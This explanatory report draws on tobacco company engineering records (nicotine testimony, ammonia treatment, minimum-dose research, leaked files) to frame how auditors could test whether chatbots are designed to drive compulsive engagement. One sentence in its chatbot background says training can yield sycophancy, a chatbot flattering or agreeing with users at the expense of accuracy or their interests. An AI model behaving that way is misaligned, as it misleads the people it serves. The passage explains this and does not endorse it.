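# What tobacco product engineering records show about auditing engagement-optimized AI

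## Background: nicotine, cigarette design and engagement in AI products

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that they did not consider nicotine addictive. Researchers at the largest of those companies had described the cigarette in internal papers as a device for delivering nicotine. Lawsuits and investigations later made those papers public, showing how much the companies had known and how deliberately they had engineered their product. Similarly, a company can build a chatbot that keeps people talking against their own interest, and an outsider who suspects this has to work out what evidence would show it.

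### The testimony and the files

Representative Ron Wyden asked each executive in turn to say, yes or no, whether he believed nicotine was addictive. *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998), in which the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids compares the testimony with company documents, reproduces the answers. Six of the seven said in nearly the same words that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said instead that cigarettes and nicotine did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction", since they did not intoxicate anyone.

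William Campbell, president of Philip Morris USA, gave the fullest defence, recorded in the hearing transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. He argued that smoking does not impair judgement, that nobody calls coffee drinkers addicts although coffee contains caffeine, and that more than 40 million Americans had quit smoking, 90 percent of them without help. He also denied that Philip Morris added nicotine to its cigarettes or manipulated the level.

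Some of this was a quarrel over a word, and a statement of belief is hard to prove false. But the companies' own people had used the word too. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of food and medicines, gathered many more such passages when it tried to bring tobacco under its authority. The FDA's *Nicotine in Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco Is a Drug* (1996) quotes Philip Morris researchers who called the cigarette a "dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine" and a senior R.J. Reynolds researcher who called it a "vehicle for delivering nicotine". In 1969 the head of research at Philip Morris told the company's board that the habit ultimately rested on the pharmacological effect of smoke on the smoker's body. (The Supreme Court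 ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the FDA this authority. Congress did so in 2009. Neither event changed what the documents said.)

Anyone using these files to prove what a company knew should check quotations against the original pages, because published versions can contain errors. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids list gives the date 1996 for an R.J. Reynolds forecast covering 1977 to 1986. It also quotes a Reynolds memo as calling nicotine "a potential drug", while the FDA version of what appears to be the same sentence has "a potent drug".

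### How nicotine produces dependence

Inhaled nicotine passes from the lungs into the blood and reaches the brain within seconds. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* gives a time of 10 to 20 seconds. *Radiosynthesis, Preclinical, and Clinical Positron Emission Tomography Studies* describes an experiment in which smokers took single puffs of cigarettes containing radioactively labelled nicotine, and a scanner began to detect the label in their brains after about 5 seconds. Other ways of taking nicotine are much slower, needing from half an hour to several hours to reach their full level.

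In the brain, nicotine binds to receptors that normally respond to acetylcholine, a natural chemical messenger. *Neuropharmacology of Nicotine Addiction and Therapeutic Strategies for Smoking Cessation* (Hefny, Karuturi and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next. The receptor opens a channel that lets sodium and calcium into the nerve cell, making the cell more likely to fire. Some of these cells release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and motivation. The extra dopamine strengthens the link between smoking and the cues around it. The receptors then temporarily stop responding. With repeated exposure, the number of receptors increases and the person develops tolerance.

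When a smoker stops, dopamine activity falls and stress signalling rises. The smoker becomes irritable, anxious and unable to concentrate, and craves a cigarette. People who relapse often do so to end that state rather than to recover the original pleasure.

Quick nicotine delivery reinforces the act that produced it. Each puff sharply raises brain nicotine almost at once, which Hefny and colleagues give as one reason cigarettes are more addictive than most medicinal forms of nicotine. Most smokeless products take about 30 minutes to bring blood nicotine to its peak, which *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* links to their lower potential for abuse. A standard 21-milligram patch is slower still, taking two to four hours to reach a steady level. *Narrative Review of Novel Nicotine-Delivery Systems and Emerging Pharmaceuticals for Tobacco Cessation* explains that the patch avoids the peaks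 and crashes of smoking.

A cigarette typically contains 10 to 14 milligrams of nicotine, but the smoker absorbs only 1 to 1.5, so designers have considerable room to change the dose. The best evidence that dose drives use comes from cigarettes with very little nicotine. The FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) reviews research in which people who smoked such cigarettes for extended periods became less dependent, smoked fewer cigarettes a day and made more attempts to quit. The review found no signs of compensation, in which smokers puff harder or smoke more to restore their usual dose. On this basis, the agency proposed a limit of 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, or roughly half a milligram in a cigarette holding 0.7 grams.

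Nicotine is not the only cause of cigarette addiction, and scientists at Philip Morris recognized this. Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018), in *Public versus Internal Conceptions of Addiction*, read the company's internal documents from the mid-1990s to 2006 and found that its scientists gave psychological, social and environmental causes as much weight as nicotine. The collection is fragmentary, as the researchers acknowledge, so they may have missed documents that contradict this finding. The finding matters for comparisons with AI because a chatbot delivers no drug. Any hold it has on a user must come through reward, habit, mood or attachment, so a blood test cannot measure the user's exposure.

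### The adjustable cigarette

A manufacturer can alter nearly every part of a cigarette, starting with the leaf blend, which matters because some tobaccos contain far more nicotine than others. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994) reports that all the executives at the 1994 hearing acknowledged that blending could adjust nicotine concentrations, but said they blended for taste and consistency.

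Part of a cigarette's filling is reconstituted tobacco sheet, which factories make by pressing a pulp of stems, scraps and dust, much as a mill makes paper. Campbell testified that 20 to 25 percent of the nicotine is lost in this process and that Philip Morris did not put it back. Tobacco Tactics' *Addiction Manipulation*, an overview from a site critical of the industry, lists additives including sugars, cocoa, liquorice and menthol, which make smoke less harsh and easier to inhale, and ammonia, which changes how readily the body takes up nicotine. The porosity of the cigarette paper affects how fast the cigarette burns and how much air mixes with the smoke.

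Cigarette filters often have a ring of tiny ventilation holes that let in air and dilute each puff. Campbell told Congress that filters cut nicotine delivery by 35 to 45 percent compared with plain tobacco in paper, and that ventilation cut it by a further 10 to 50 percent. The standard delivery figures come from smoking machines, which do not smoke the way people do. Tobacco Tactics notes that smokers of filtered cigarettes puff more deeply and more often, and that their fingers cover the holes.

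Campbell conceded that low-tar cigarettes had slightly more nicotine relative to tar, and said this was because filters catch tar more efficiently than nicotine. Two years later the FDA said manufacturers used this selective filtering by design, to keep nicotine up while tar came down. A laboratory can measure the ratio in any cigarette it buys, but the measurement cannot show which explanation is right. An investigator needs design records to determine that, meaning the internal documents, logs and settings that show what a company built its product to do and what its staff knew.

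### Chatbots and engagement

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use mainly for a personal relationship, such as Replika or a character on Character.AI. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that people use mainly for tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The two differ more in how people use them than in their technology, and the categories easily overlap. For example, someone may ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet and later confide in it.

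Both kinds run on a language model, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. At this stage it can continue almost any passage but is erratic in conversation, so they train it further on examples of good conversations. They then train it on comparisons in which people or other AI models pick the better of two replies. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new replies, and then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

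Training shifts the chatbot towards whatever the judges rewarded, including things nobody meant to reward. If the judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A developer can also include signs of engagement in the scoring.

Training is only one way the company shapes the product. It also writes standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, decides what the model remembers about a user, gives it a personality and chooses when the app sends notifications. The company can change any of these within hours, or release a new model under an old name. It can compare versions with an A/B test, a live experiment that gives different versions to randomly assigned groups of users and measures how their behavior differs.

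A chatbot can be harder to examine than a cigarette because last month's version may exist only on the company's servers, in several variants, while a sealed pack from 1994 still holds the product that smokers bought that year. But the effects of a chatbot's design may be easier to study, because a well-run A/B test directly measures how a design change affected use. If the company kept the results, an auditor may find in one file what tobacco researchers had to piece together from many studies.

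Engagement means how much and how often people use a product. Companies count minutes, messages, sessions and return visits, and they often track retention, the share of new users still using the product after a week or a month. They want these numbers to rise for ordinary commercial reasons. Longer sessions let apps that carry advertising show more of it, subscribers who come back are more likely to renew, and investors read growth in use as a sign of future revenue. The incentive does not always favour longer conversations, because every reply uses computing power that the company has to pay for. A company that charges a flat monthly fee would rather have customers who return every day than customers who use the product constantly.

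Engagement optimization is choosing or training a product to increase a measure of engagement. It is not necessarily harmful, since people also return to things that help them. It becomes a problem when it conflicts with user interest, meaning what people would endorse on reflection about their own use rather than what they do in the moment.

### The four claims an auditor must separate

The accusation that a company "made an addictive chatbot" bundles together several assertions. An auditor has to take them apart:

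1. Effect: the product, or some feature of it, makes people use it more or makes it harder for them to stop.
2. Knowledge: its makers knew of that effect.
3. Design: they built or adjusted the product in order to produce it.
4. Harm: the resulting use damages the user.

Evidence of effect, knowledge or design does not by itself establish the other two. Philip Morris scientists found that rats would give themselves nicotine, which the FDA treated as a hallmark of an addictive drug. Campbell replied that the company's scientists had described nicotine as only a weak reinforcer in their manuscript and had reported no physical dependence, and that other researchers had already published the basic finding. Whichever side was right about nicotine's effect, the experiments show that the company was studying the question, which is relevant to knowledge. They do not show that anyone changed a cigarette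 because of the results. The case for design needed other documents, such as the industry's estimates of the minimum and optimum doses of nicotine that a cigarette must deliver.

Nicotine drives the addiction but is not the main cause of tobacco-related disease, according to Hefny and colleagues. The damage comes largely from other substances in the smoke. The FDA attributes 480,000 premature deaths a year in the United States to smoking, a figure that a memo about nicotine doses could not have established. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of smoke. Spending three hours a day with an AI companion may leave one person more isolated and help another through a difficult period, and an auditor cannot tell which has happened from the hours alone.

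The law sometimes treats foreseeable effects as intended ones. In 1996 the FDA argued that it could find a drug effect "intended" if a reasonable manufacturer would have foreseen it, or if consumers mainly used the product for it, even without any internal document. This standard is too broad for auditing, though it may be sensible for deciding which products a drug regulator should oversee. Coffee sellers know that caffeine brings customers back, but that doesn't mean they adjust the caffeine for that purpose.

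Judge Gladys Kessler decided the federal government's case against the tobacco companies in 2006, ruling on each allegation separately. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she found companies had manipulated nicotine to increase and perpetuate addiction, but that the government had failed to prove they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes. Liggett, the smallest defendant, was not held liable.

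## How cigarettes were engineered to deliver nicotine

Judge Kessler found that cigarette makers manipulated nicotine in more than one way. A manufacturer can control how much nicotine the tobacco holds, change the chemical form in which it reaches the smoker, and make the smoke mild enough to inhale deeply. The best-known technique is treating tobacco with ammonia, but its effect on smokers has been the hardest to demonstrate.

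### Free-base nicotine

Nicotine is a weak base, so it tends to take up a proton (a hydrogen ion) from any acid around it. Protonated nicotine carries an electric charge, hardly evaporates and passes poorly through cell membranes. Free-base nicotine, which lacks the proton, evaporates and crosses membranes more readily. According to *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke*, free-base nicotine might act sooner because it passes through the fatty membranes of cells more easily and because, as a vapor, it does not first have to leave a smoke droplet.

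The split between the two forms depends on acidity, which chemists measure on the pH scale, where lower numbers mean more acid. At a pH of about 8, half of the nicotine molecules carry the proton. Chemists call this balance point the pKa. Each step of one pH unit changes the ratio of free-base to protonated nicotine tenfold, so the ratio is 10^(pH − pKa). Turning that ratio into a share of all the nicotine gives:

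free-base share = 1 / (1 + 10^(pKa − pH))

At pH 6 the exponent is 2, so the share of free nicotine is 1/101, or about 1 percent. At pH 7 it is 1/11, or about 9 percent. At pH 7.5 the exponent is 0.5, and since 10^0.5 is about 3.16, the share is about 1/4.16, or 24 percent. Raising the pH by half a unit therefore frees much more nicotine when the smoke is near neutral than when it is acidic.

The formula does not apply simply to smoke, because the pH scale describes solutions in water and smoke is an aerosol of tiny droplets that are only about 10 percent water. The FDA chemist Jeong-Im (2015), in *Effects of Increases of Ammonia and Other Basic Compounds*, describes how laboratories get around this. They dissolve the smoke in water and test the water, draw smoke across a wet electrode, or measure the free-base nicotine and use the formula to work back to a pH. These methods give different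 results. For the same Marlboro Lights cigarettes, one team measured a pH of 5.3 in the water and about 6.3 at the electrode, which the formula would convert to free-base shares of 0.2 and 2 percent. The free-base share also changes as the smoke travels to the lungs, because ammonia and free-base nicotine both evaporate from the droplets. Smoke pH can help rank brands that one laboratory tested by one method, but it is a poor guide to the actual share of free-base nicotine.

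The Independent's *'Freebase' nicotine* reports that the chemist James Pankow and colleagues later measured the free-base share itself. They found 2.7 percent in Camel, 5 to 6.2 percent in Winston, up to 9.6 percent in Marlboro and 36 percent in a speciality brand, American Spirit. The makers of American Spirit advertised its tobacco as additive-free, so a high share does not by itself show that ammonia was added.

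### Ammonia and the rise of Marlboro

Ammonia is a stronger base than nicotine, so adding it to tobacco should pull protons off the nicotine. Cigarette makers had a reason to want this, because smokers absorb essentially all the nicotine relatively slowly at a normal smoke pH of about 6 or below, according to an internal industry report quoted in Innovations Report's *OHSU researcher publishes first measurements of "free-base" nicotine in cigarette smoke*.

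But Philip Morris seems to have come to ammonia by a different route. Stevenson and Proctor (2008) point out in *The secret and soul of Marlboro* that the industry already used ammonia to bring out certain flavors, expand tobacco so that less of it filled a cigarette, help make reconstituted sheet, and even remove nicotine. By the early 1960s, they write, Philip Morris was also using it to free-base the nicotine in smoke.

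This appears to have begun with the sheet. For *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Freedman (1995) interviewed Howard Spielberg, who had managed Philip Morris's flavor group until 1993. Spielberg recalled that an early kind of sheet called bandcast "just fell apart during processing". The company experimented with ammonia compounds and found that one, diammonium phosphate (DAP), released pectins from the tobacco that glued the sheet together. DAP also changed the cigarette's taste. Brown & Williamson staff who studied the product decades later wrote that they did not know whether Philip Morris had planned this or discovered it by accident.

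Whatever ammonia's first purpose, Philip Morris had noticed its connection with nicotine by 1966. Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*, a selection of documents from a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota, cites a company paper from that year reporting that ammonia enhanced nicotine delivery by raising the pH. In another Philip Morris paper, which Jeong-Im quotes, the writers speculated that the freed pectin formed a complex with nicotine and then released it in free-base form as the cigarette burned. They expected this to put more nicotine in the gas and produce a stronger "smoke impact." In 1991, a company researcher reported testing the idea by passing smoke through acid-coated tubes, which capture nicotine from the gas. Smoke from ammonia-treated tobacco left more nicotine in the tubes. This is decent evidence that ammonia changed the smoke, but the tests did not involve smokers.

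Marlboro has been the world's best-selling cigarette since 1972, according to *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes*. Brown & Williamson's analysts noted that its "explosive growth" coincided with the changes in manufacturing, but it also coincided with the cowboy advertising. Philip Morris relaunched Marlboro, until then mainly a women's cigarette, in 1954 and made the cowboy its only "Marlboro Man" in 1963. By its own account, the company began putting DAP into bandcast in the 1960s. Sales figures therefore cannot show how much of the growth came from the chemistry and how much from the advertising.

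Rival companies were less cautious. In 1973 Lorillard researchers reported a smoke pH of 7.12 for Kool and 6.98 for Marlboro, and took the numbers as "confirming the relationship between high smoke pH and cigarette sales increase", though two brands are too few to confirm a correlation. The same year, C. E. Teague of R.J. Reynolds wrote a paper on how smoke pH correlated with the impact of nicotine and with sales. The inference may have been wrong, but it shows that the companies thought they were competing over nicotine's impact.

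Brown & Williamson went furthest, or at least left the fullest account. Its staff took Marlboro apart in an effort whose stated aim was "beating Marlboro", and in a 1992 report they judged ammonia technology to be "the key factor" in the brand's character, taste and delivery. Freedman describes an experiment from that report in which they measured the free nicotine in Marlboro's ammonia-rich tobacco sheet, called bandcast, before and after it went into a finished cigarette. The level almost tripled. They concluded that ammonia had freed nicotine in the surrounding leaf and that the sheet had picked it up.

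The company also developed its own version of the sheet, called CPCL. In an experimental cigarette made entirely of CPCL, 22 percent of the tobacco's nicotine reached the smoke, compared with the normal 12 to 15 percent. This result is weak evidence about the cigarettes on sale, because CPCL was only a minor part of their blend. However, Brown & Williamson recorded that a blend with 9 percent CPCL had "higher impact" than the same blend without it.

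These findings appear in a 54-page handbook that the company issued in 1991 to its leaf blenders and product developers. According to the handbook, ammonia reacts with the nicotine salts in tobacco and releases free nicotine, so it "can act as an impact booster". The handbook linked free nicotine to the impact and satisfaction that smokers reported, and stated that the company put ammonia-releasing chemicals into almost all its non-menthol brands. It also reported that among competitors, Lorillard applied DAP directly to the leaf, R.J. Reynolds appeared to treat the sheet in Winston and some other brands, and only Liggett appeared not to use the technique.

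The handbook is second-hand evidence about Philip Morris, since an imitator can misjudge why a rival did something. But it is very strong evidence about Brown & Williamson, because it shows that the company was telling its cigarette designers what an ingredient did to nicotine while using that ingredient in most of its range.

The handbook is weaker evidence than it appears because the word "impact" is ambiguous. FDA officials regarded it, along with "satisfaction", as a euphemism for the drug effect of nicotine. But the industry also used it in a narrower sense. *An Analytical Perspective on Determination of Free Base Nicotine in E-Liquids* quotes this meaning as a "sudden, sharp but short lived sensation" at the back of the throat. In that sense, an impact booster strengthens the throat sensation and may not change the dose that reaches the brain. The two meanings are not fully separable,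 because free-base nicotine causes the sensation and a smoker can learn to associate it with the drug. Still, the handbook shows an intention to change the form of the nicotine more clearly than an intention to deepen addiction.

### The companies' reply

The industry said publicly that it used ammonia solely for flavor, for processing and to make smoke less harsh, according to Willems, Rambali and colleagues (2006) in *Significance of ammonium compounds on nicotine exposure to cigarette smokers*. Spielberg's account supports the claim that ammonia helped bind the sheet, and the handbook itself links ammonia to better taste and less irritation. The claim that ammonia had no other purpose is harder to support. In the 1970s Philip Morris began moving to a cheaper kind of sheet and added DAP and urea, another source of ammonia, to that sheet too. The need to bind the earlier bandcast sheet cannot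 explain this, though taste might. Brown & Williamson's analysts thought the additions had kept up the brand's nicotine delivery.

Freedman asked the companies about the claims in the Brown & Williamson papers. Lorillard said it had tested DAP in larger amounts than it used commercially and had seen no increase in the transfer of nicotine to smoke. R.J. Reynolds called its additions minuscule and said they did not affect the ammonia or nicotine in smoke. Brown & Williamson said that ammonia did not increase the amount of nicotine a smoker absorbed, and that the technology had been on the public record in patents for more than 25 years.

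Most of these denials concern the amount of nicotine, but the accusation was about its form and how fast it acts. Machine yield, the tar and nicotine a smoking machine collects under a fixed puffing routine, cannot settle the matter because it counts protonated and free-base nicotine together. Jack Henningfield, then at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, pointed out that a cigarette with ammonia would therefore give the same reading as one without, even if it delivered more potent nicotine. Philip Morris did deny an effect on the rate of absorption as well as on the amount. R.J. Reynolds said it could not measure free nicotine and regarded it as theoretical, which is hard to reconcile with Teague's 1973 paper.

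After visiting Brown & Williamson's headquarters, FDA officials asked the company about DAP. Its law firm, King & Spalding, replied that DAP's primary purpose was to improve taste and body and reduce irritation. The letter acknowledged that DAP also increased nicotine delivery, but called this "an incidental effect". The company thus conceded that it knew about the effect and disputed only that it was intended. The letter may also contradict what the company later told Freedman about absorption, depending on whether "delivery" and "absorption" mean the same thing.

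### Does ammonia raise nicotine uptake?

Jeong-Im reviewed the experiments for the FDA in 2015, when the agency had to decide how to treat new cigarettes that contained more ammonia than older ones. Some of the studies used only smoking machines. Callicutt and colleagues (2006) made copies of Marlboro Lights and gradually removed all the ammonia-forming ingredients from the tobacco sheet. Ammonia in the smoke fell from 14.9 to 8.5 micrograms per cigarette, but smoke pH hardly changed, and nicotine in the smoke stayed at about 0.8 milligrams, or roughly 7 percent of the nicotine in the tobacco. Ellis and colleagues found similar results in 1999.

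Those results concern total nicotine, so they don't show whether smokers absorb it more quickly. Three other studies measured nicotine in the blood of people who smoked cigarettes with different amounts of ammonia. Van Amsterdam, Sleijffers and colleagues (2011) reported one of them in *Effect of ammonia in cigarette tobacco on nicotine absorption in human smokers*. Jeong-Im describes the other two, by Armitage and colleagues and by McKinney and colleagues.

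| Study | Smokers | Ammonia in the cigarettes compared | Blood sampled | Significant difference in nicotine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armitage and colleagues (2004) | 10 | 16, 26 and 38 micrograms in smoke | Vein | None |
| van Amsterdam and colleagues (2011) | 51 | 0.89 and 3.43 milligrams of ammonium salts per gram of tobacco | Vein | None |
| McKinney and colleagues (2012) | 34 | 10.1 and 18.9 micrograms in smoke per gram of tobacco | Artery | None |

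Armitage and colleagues had cigarettes made with the same leaf, paper and filter but different ammonia compounds. Their ten volunteers held the smoke in the mouth, drew it in with a small breath that reached only the airways, or inhaled it with a normal breath of half a liter. This design had some chance of detecting an effect of free-base nicotine even if it occurred in only one part of the respiratory tract, but the researchers found no difference between the cigarettes with any of the three methods.

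The Dutch study compared two commercial brands, Caballero Smooth and Gauloises Brunes, which had the same declared nicotine yield although one contained nearly four times as much ammonium. It did not find that the extra ammonium raised nicotine uptake. This result is more persuasive because the study came from the Dutch public health institute and because the researchers had suspected that ammonium might raise uptake, as the trial's entry in the register Onderzoek met Mensen shows.

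A reasonable objection to both studies is that they drew blood from veins. Inhaled nicotine travels from the lungs to the heart and through the arteries to the brain within seconds. By the time it reaches a vein in the arm, a brief early peak may have flattened out. McKinney and colleagues therefore sampled arterial blood, at first every second, for about a minute after the start of inhalation. The curves for the two cigarettes were still statistically the same. The volunteers had to smoke through a purpose-built apparatus, and manufacturers who wanted FDA clearance supplied the paper to the agency. But the experiment directly tested the speed of delivery, the part of the accusation that the earlier studies had missed.

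One plausible reason for the lack of an effect is that the lungs absorb nicotine so fast that its form in the smoke makes little difference. The National Academies' *Clearing the Smoke* notes that pH influences absorption in the mouth, whereas the large surface of the small airways rapidly absorbs smoke from any source. The European Commission's *Addictiveness and attractiveness of tobacco additives* says that a higher pH seems to help the body absorb nicotine from smokeless tobacco, but calls the effect in smoked tobacco uncertain. Another possible reason is that ammonia never raises the pH of smoke by much. Lauterbach and colleagues suggested that it reacts with sugars in the tobacco to form compounds that release acids as they burn, cancelling out the added base.

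These studies don't rule out an effect at higher doses of ammonia. The pH values they covered ran only from about 5.3 to 6.3, which the formula converts to a free-base share of 0.2 to 2 percent. Lorillard's 1973 figures for Marlboro and Kool were around 7, though differences in method may explain some of the gap. No study included a cigarette with enough ammonia to be sure to change the free-base share, so the experiments had no check on whether they could detect an effect. Many of the cigarettes also had heavily ventilated filters, and the extra air may have hidden a difference. Comparisons made after 2000 cannot show what effect ammonia had in the Marlboro of 1965.

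Jeong-Im found no conclusive evidence that ammonia at typical American levels substantially increases the nicotine available to the body, and recommended testing larger amounts, up to the point where smokers notice an off taste. That conclusion seems right, because the null results are consistent enough to make a large effect at ordinary levels unlikely. The blenders' handbook does not prove that ammonia made Marlboro more addictive.

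### Nicotine apart from tar

The evidence is stronger for a cruder kind of control, setting the amount of nicotine independently of the tar. Tar is the particles in smoke other than water and nicotine, and it contains most of the substances that cause cancer. In an ordinary cigarette, tar and nicotine tend to rise and fall together, so the companies could present nicotine as something that came with the taste.

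Tobacco companies' own chemists knew that they could control how much nicotine a cigarette contained. *The Role of Nicotine in Cigarette Design* collects patents and internal papers, beginning with a 1929 patent for removing nicotine from tobacco. In 1959 an R.J. Reynolds document described meeting "the physiological requirements of the smoker" by extracting the tobacco and then applying the optimum amount of nicotine to it. In 1963 a Brown & Williamson researcher wrote to the company's parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), about how to vary nicotine and sugar to win customers. The researcher thought sales patterns suggested a probable link between nicotine level and consumer acceptance. Brown & Williamson could already set both ingredients "to almost any desired level management might require", and a breeding program already under way there later contributed to Y-1, a high-nicotine tobacco.

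In 1978, Philip Morris researchers wanted to know how people would react to cigarettes with normal tar and almost no nicotine, so they treated tobacco with steam and ammonia for 25 minutes to remove nicotine. This cut the tobacco's alkaloids, which are mostly nicotine, from 1.56 percent to 0.07 percent, or 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco. The FDA proposed the same figure as a legal limit in 2025.

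So Philip Morris had made a cigarette at roughly the proposed nicotine limit nearly half a century before the proposal. After that, the company left nicotine in its ordinary cigarettes by choice, but its ability to remove the nicotine doesn't show why it made that choice. A brewer who can make alcohol-free beer may keep selling regular beer simply because customers ask for it. To establish the company's purpose, an investigator needs a record of what it thought nicotine was doing for its sales.

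### The search for the lowest dose

Several companies tried to find out how little nicotine a cigarette could deliver without losing the smoker. The question had commercial urgency, because customers were moving to brands with lower tar and nicotine ratings, and a company that cut too far might help them quit. *The Role of Nicotine in Cigarette Design* reproduces the relevant lines with their dates:

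- 1965, Philip Morris: "Determine minimum nicotine required to keep human smoker 'hooked.'"
- 1971, R.J. Reynolds: "Habituating level of nicotine (how low can we go?)"
- 1972, R.J. Reynolds: a call to define the minimum nicotine for "satisfaction", including the size, frequency and form of the dose.
- 1977, Lorillard: an estimate that the smoke must contain about 0.4 to 0.5 milligrams per cigarette to produce "the desired results".
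- 1980, Lorillard: "Determine the minimum level of nicotine that will allow continued smoking."
- 1982, Philip Morris: a statement that a threshold for nicotine's effects lies between 0.1 and 0.3 milligrams.

Most of these lines state aims. Only the 1977 and 1982 entries give results, and those results address slightly different questions. Lorillard offered an estimate but called the true level unknown. The Philip Morris figure is a threshold for nicotine's effects, and a dose large enough to affect a person's body could still be too small to keep that person buying cigarettes.

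The figures nevertheless fit what researchers found later. If a cigarette at the FDA's proposed limit contains half a milligram of nicotine and 12 to 15 percent of it reaches the smoke, which is Brown & Williamson's normal range, the smoker would get 0.06 to 0.08 milligrams. That is below both companies' figures, and people who smoked broadly similar cigarettes in trials became less dependent. The calculation is rough because smokers do not puff like machines, but the companies' figures were apparently in about the right range.

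These lines are the strongest evidence of knowledge in the engineering records. The meaning of "impact" in the ammonia papers is debatable, but a project to keep a smoker hooked, or to identify the dose that permits continued smoking, is much harder to explain innocently when the same companies were saying in public that people smoked for the taste. The target in the 1980 line is continued smoking. A firm trying to reduce its customers' exposure to nicotine might also look for a minimum dose, but it would have had reason to go below the dose that sustained smoking.

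These quotations are weaker evidence about product design, because a research objective is not a product specification. None of them shows a blender setting the nicotine in a named brand at the threshold. That evidence has to come from other records, such as blend formulas or the minutes of meetings where managers chose between prototypes.

### Making smoke easier to inhale

*Research Progress on Nicotine Control Methods in Tobacco Products* describes a tradeoff for manufacturers, since too much nicotine too quickly irritates the mouth and throat, and too little leaves the smoker unsatisfied. Additives that soften the smoke let a company keep the nicotine without the discomfort.

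According to Brown & Williamson's analysis of Marlboro, sugar rose from 9.5 percent of the blend before 1953 to 12.3 percent by the end of 1956. After 1988, two ingredients that retain moisture also increased, glycerine by 15 percent and propylene glycol by 36 percent. The analysts did not explain the increase in sugar, and they discussed the other two ingredients in terms of moisture and smoke quality. The FDA linked these ingredients to nicotine, arguing that sugars mask a harshness that grows with the nicotine level, and that moisture helps smoke particles merge into larger ones that are easier to inhale.

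Besides softening the smoke, sugar may make cigarettes more addictive. It produces acetaldehyde when it burns, and the European Commission report notes that laboratory animals will give themselves acetaldehyde intravenously and that it makes nicotine more addictive in them. These findings don't establish whether the amount in cigarette smoke has the same effect on people. The report also says that menthol may increase addictiveness indirectly by making it easier to inhale deeply.

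RIVM's *Ammonium compounds* (2018), a factsheet from the Dutch public health institute, says that an additive which makes smoking more appealing can sustain the habit and so expose the smoker to more toxic smoke, regardless of its effect on nicotine absorption. If that is correct, the companies' defence that ammonia merely improved the taste is weaker than it sounds. This link between appeal and dependence also makes purpose very difficult to prove, because every food and drink company tries to make its product pleasant. A recipe with more sugar is evidence of design for appeal, but to show design for dependence, an investigator would need a document in which someone connected the sugar to the nicotine.

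### Which claims the evidence supports

An auditor has to separate four claims. These records provide almost no evidence for the claim of harm, because the damage comes mainly from parts of the smoke other than nicotine. For the other three claims, the strength of the evidence varies greatly by technique.

| Evidence | Effect | Knowledge | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company papers on ammonia | Changed the form of nicotine in some tests | Strong that companies believed it raised delivery | Strong for Brown & Williamson, with taste as a second purpose |
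| Blood studies of ammonia | No difference found at usual levels | No bearing | No bearing |
| Control of nicotine apart from tar | Strong, given the later low-nicotine trials | Strong | Strong on ability, weaker on motive |
| Threshold research | Suggestive estimates | Very strong | Strong on research aims, thin on actual products |
| Sugars, menthol and moisture | Plausible, partly from animals | Some | Strong for appeal, weak for dependence |

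The records are stronger evidence of why companies used ammonia than of what it did to smokers. Brown & Williamson believed that free nicotine sold cigarettes, copied a rival's method of producing it, and taught that method to its blenders. If the blood studies are right, the company may have been mistaken about what reached the smoker's brain, but its intention would be the same. Intention was what counted for the FDA in the 1990s. David Kessler, the agency's commissioner at the time (not the judge of the same surname), testified in the government's lawsuit that the law defined a drug partly by what its maker intended it to do to the body, so the agency had to gather evidence of intent (*United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler*, 2004).

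The same gap between intent and result can occur in a software company. A team may write in a memo that a new feature will keep users talking to a chatbot, release it, and then find in an A/B test that conversations have not become longer. The memo would still be good evidence of what the team wanted, but not of whether the feature worked.

The statements that the court ordered the tobacco companies to publish keep to this distinction, whether or not by design. As reproduced in Stops With Me's *Corrective Statements*, they say that the companies intentionally made cigarettes more addictive, with enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. They list filters and paper among the ways to maximize the nicotine a smoker takes in, but they mention ammonia only as an additive to make the cigarette taste less harsh.

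## How the tobacco records came out and which ones proved intent

The court that ordered those statements had an enormous record of internal company documents, but for decades people who sued the industry had almost none. A smoker first sued in 1954, and according to Walburn, one of the lawyers who later represented the state of Minnesota, the companies produced virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. Lawsuits in the 1980s uncovered a few, and the FDA had seen only a handful when it opened its formal investigation in February 1994. By May 1997 the companies had given Minnesota more than 30 million pages.

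### The leak and the informants

The first large batch of records came from Merrill Williams, a paralegal with no legal power to demand them. His job at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, was to review internal cigarette company documents, and he took some of them. On May 12, 1994, a box of about 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson's files reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). PBS reported that the return address was "Mr. Butts", a cartoon character who tries to talk children into smoking. A week later, ABC broadcast a story about the papers without identifying Glantz as its source. Glantz explains in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (2025) that he wanted time to write about them before having to deal with lawsuits.

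Brown & Williamson sued to make the university library hand over the papers, but lost. The company also released about 4,000 more pages to counter the ones in the box. Glantz (2021) recalls in *Tobacco documents* that the new pages filled in gaps and made the story even more damning.

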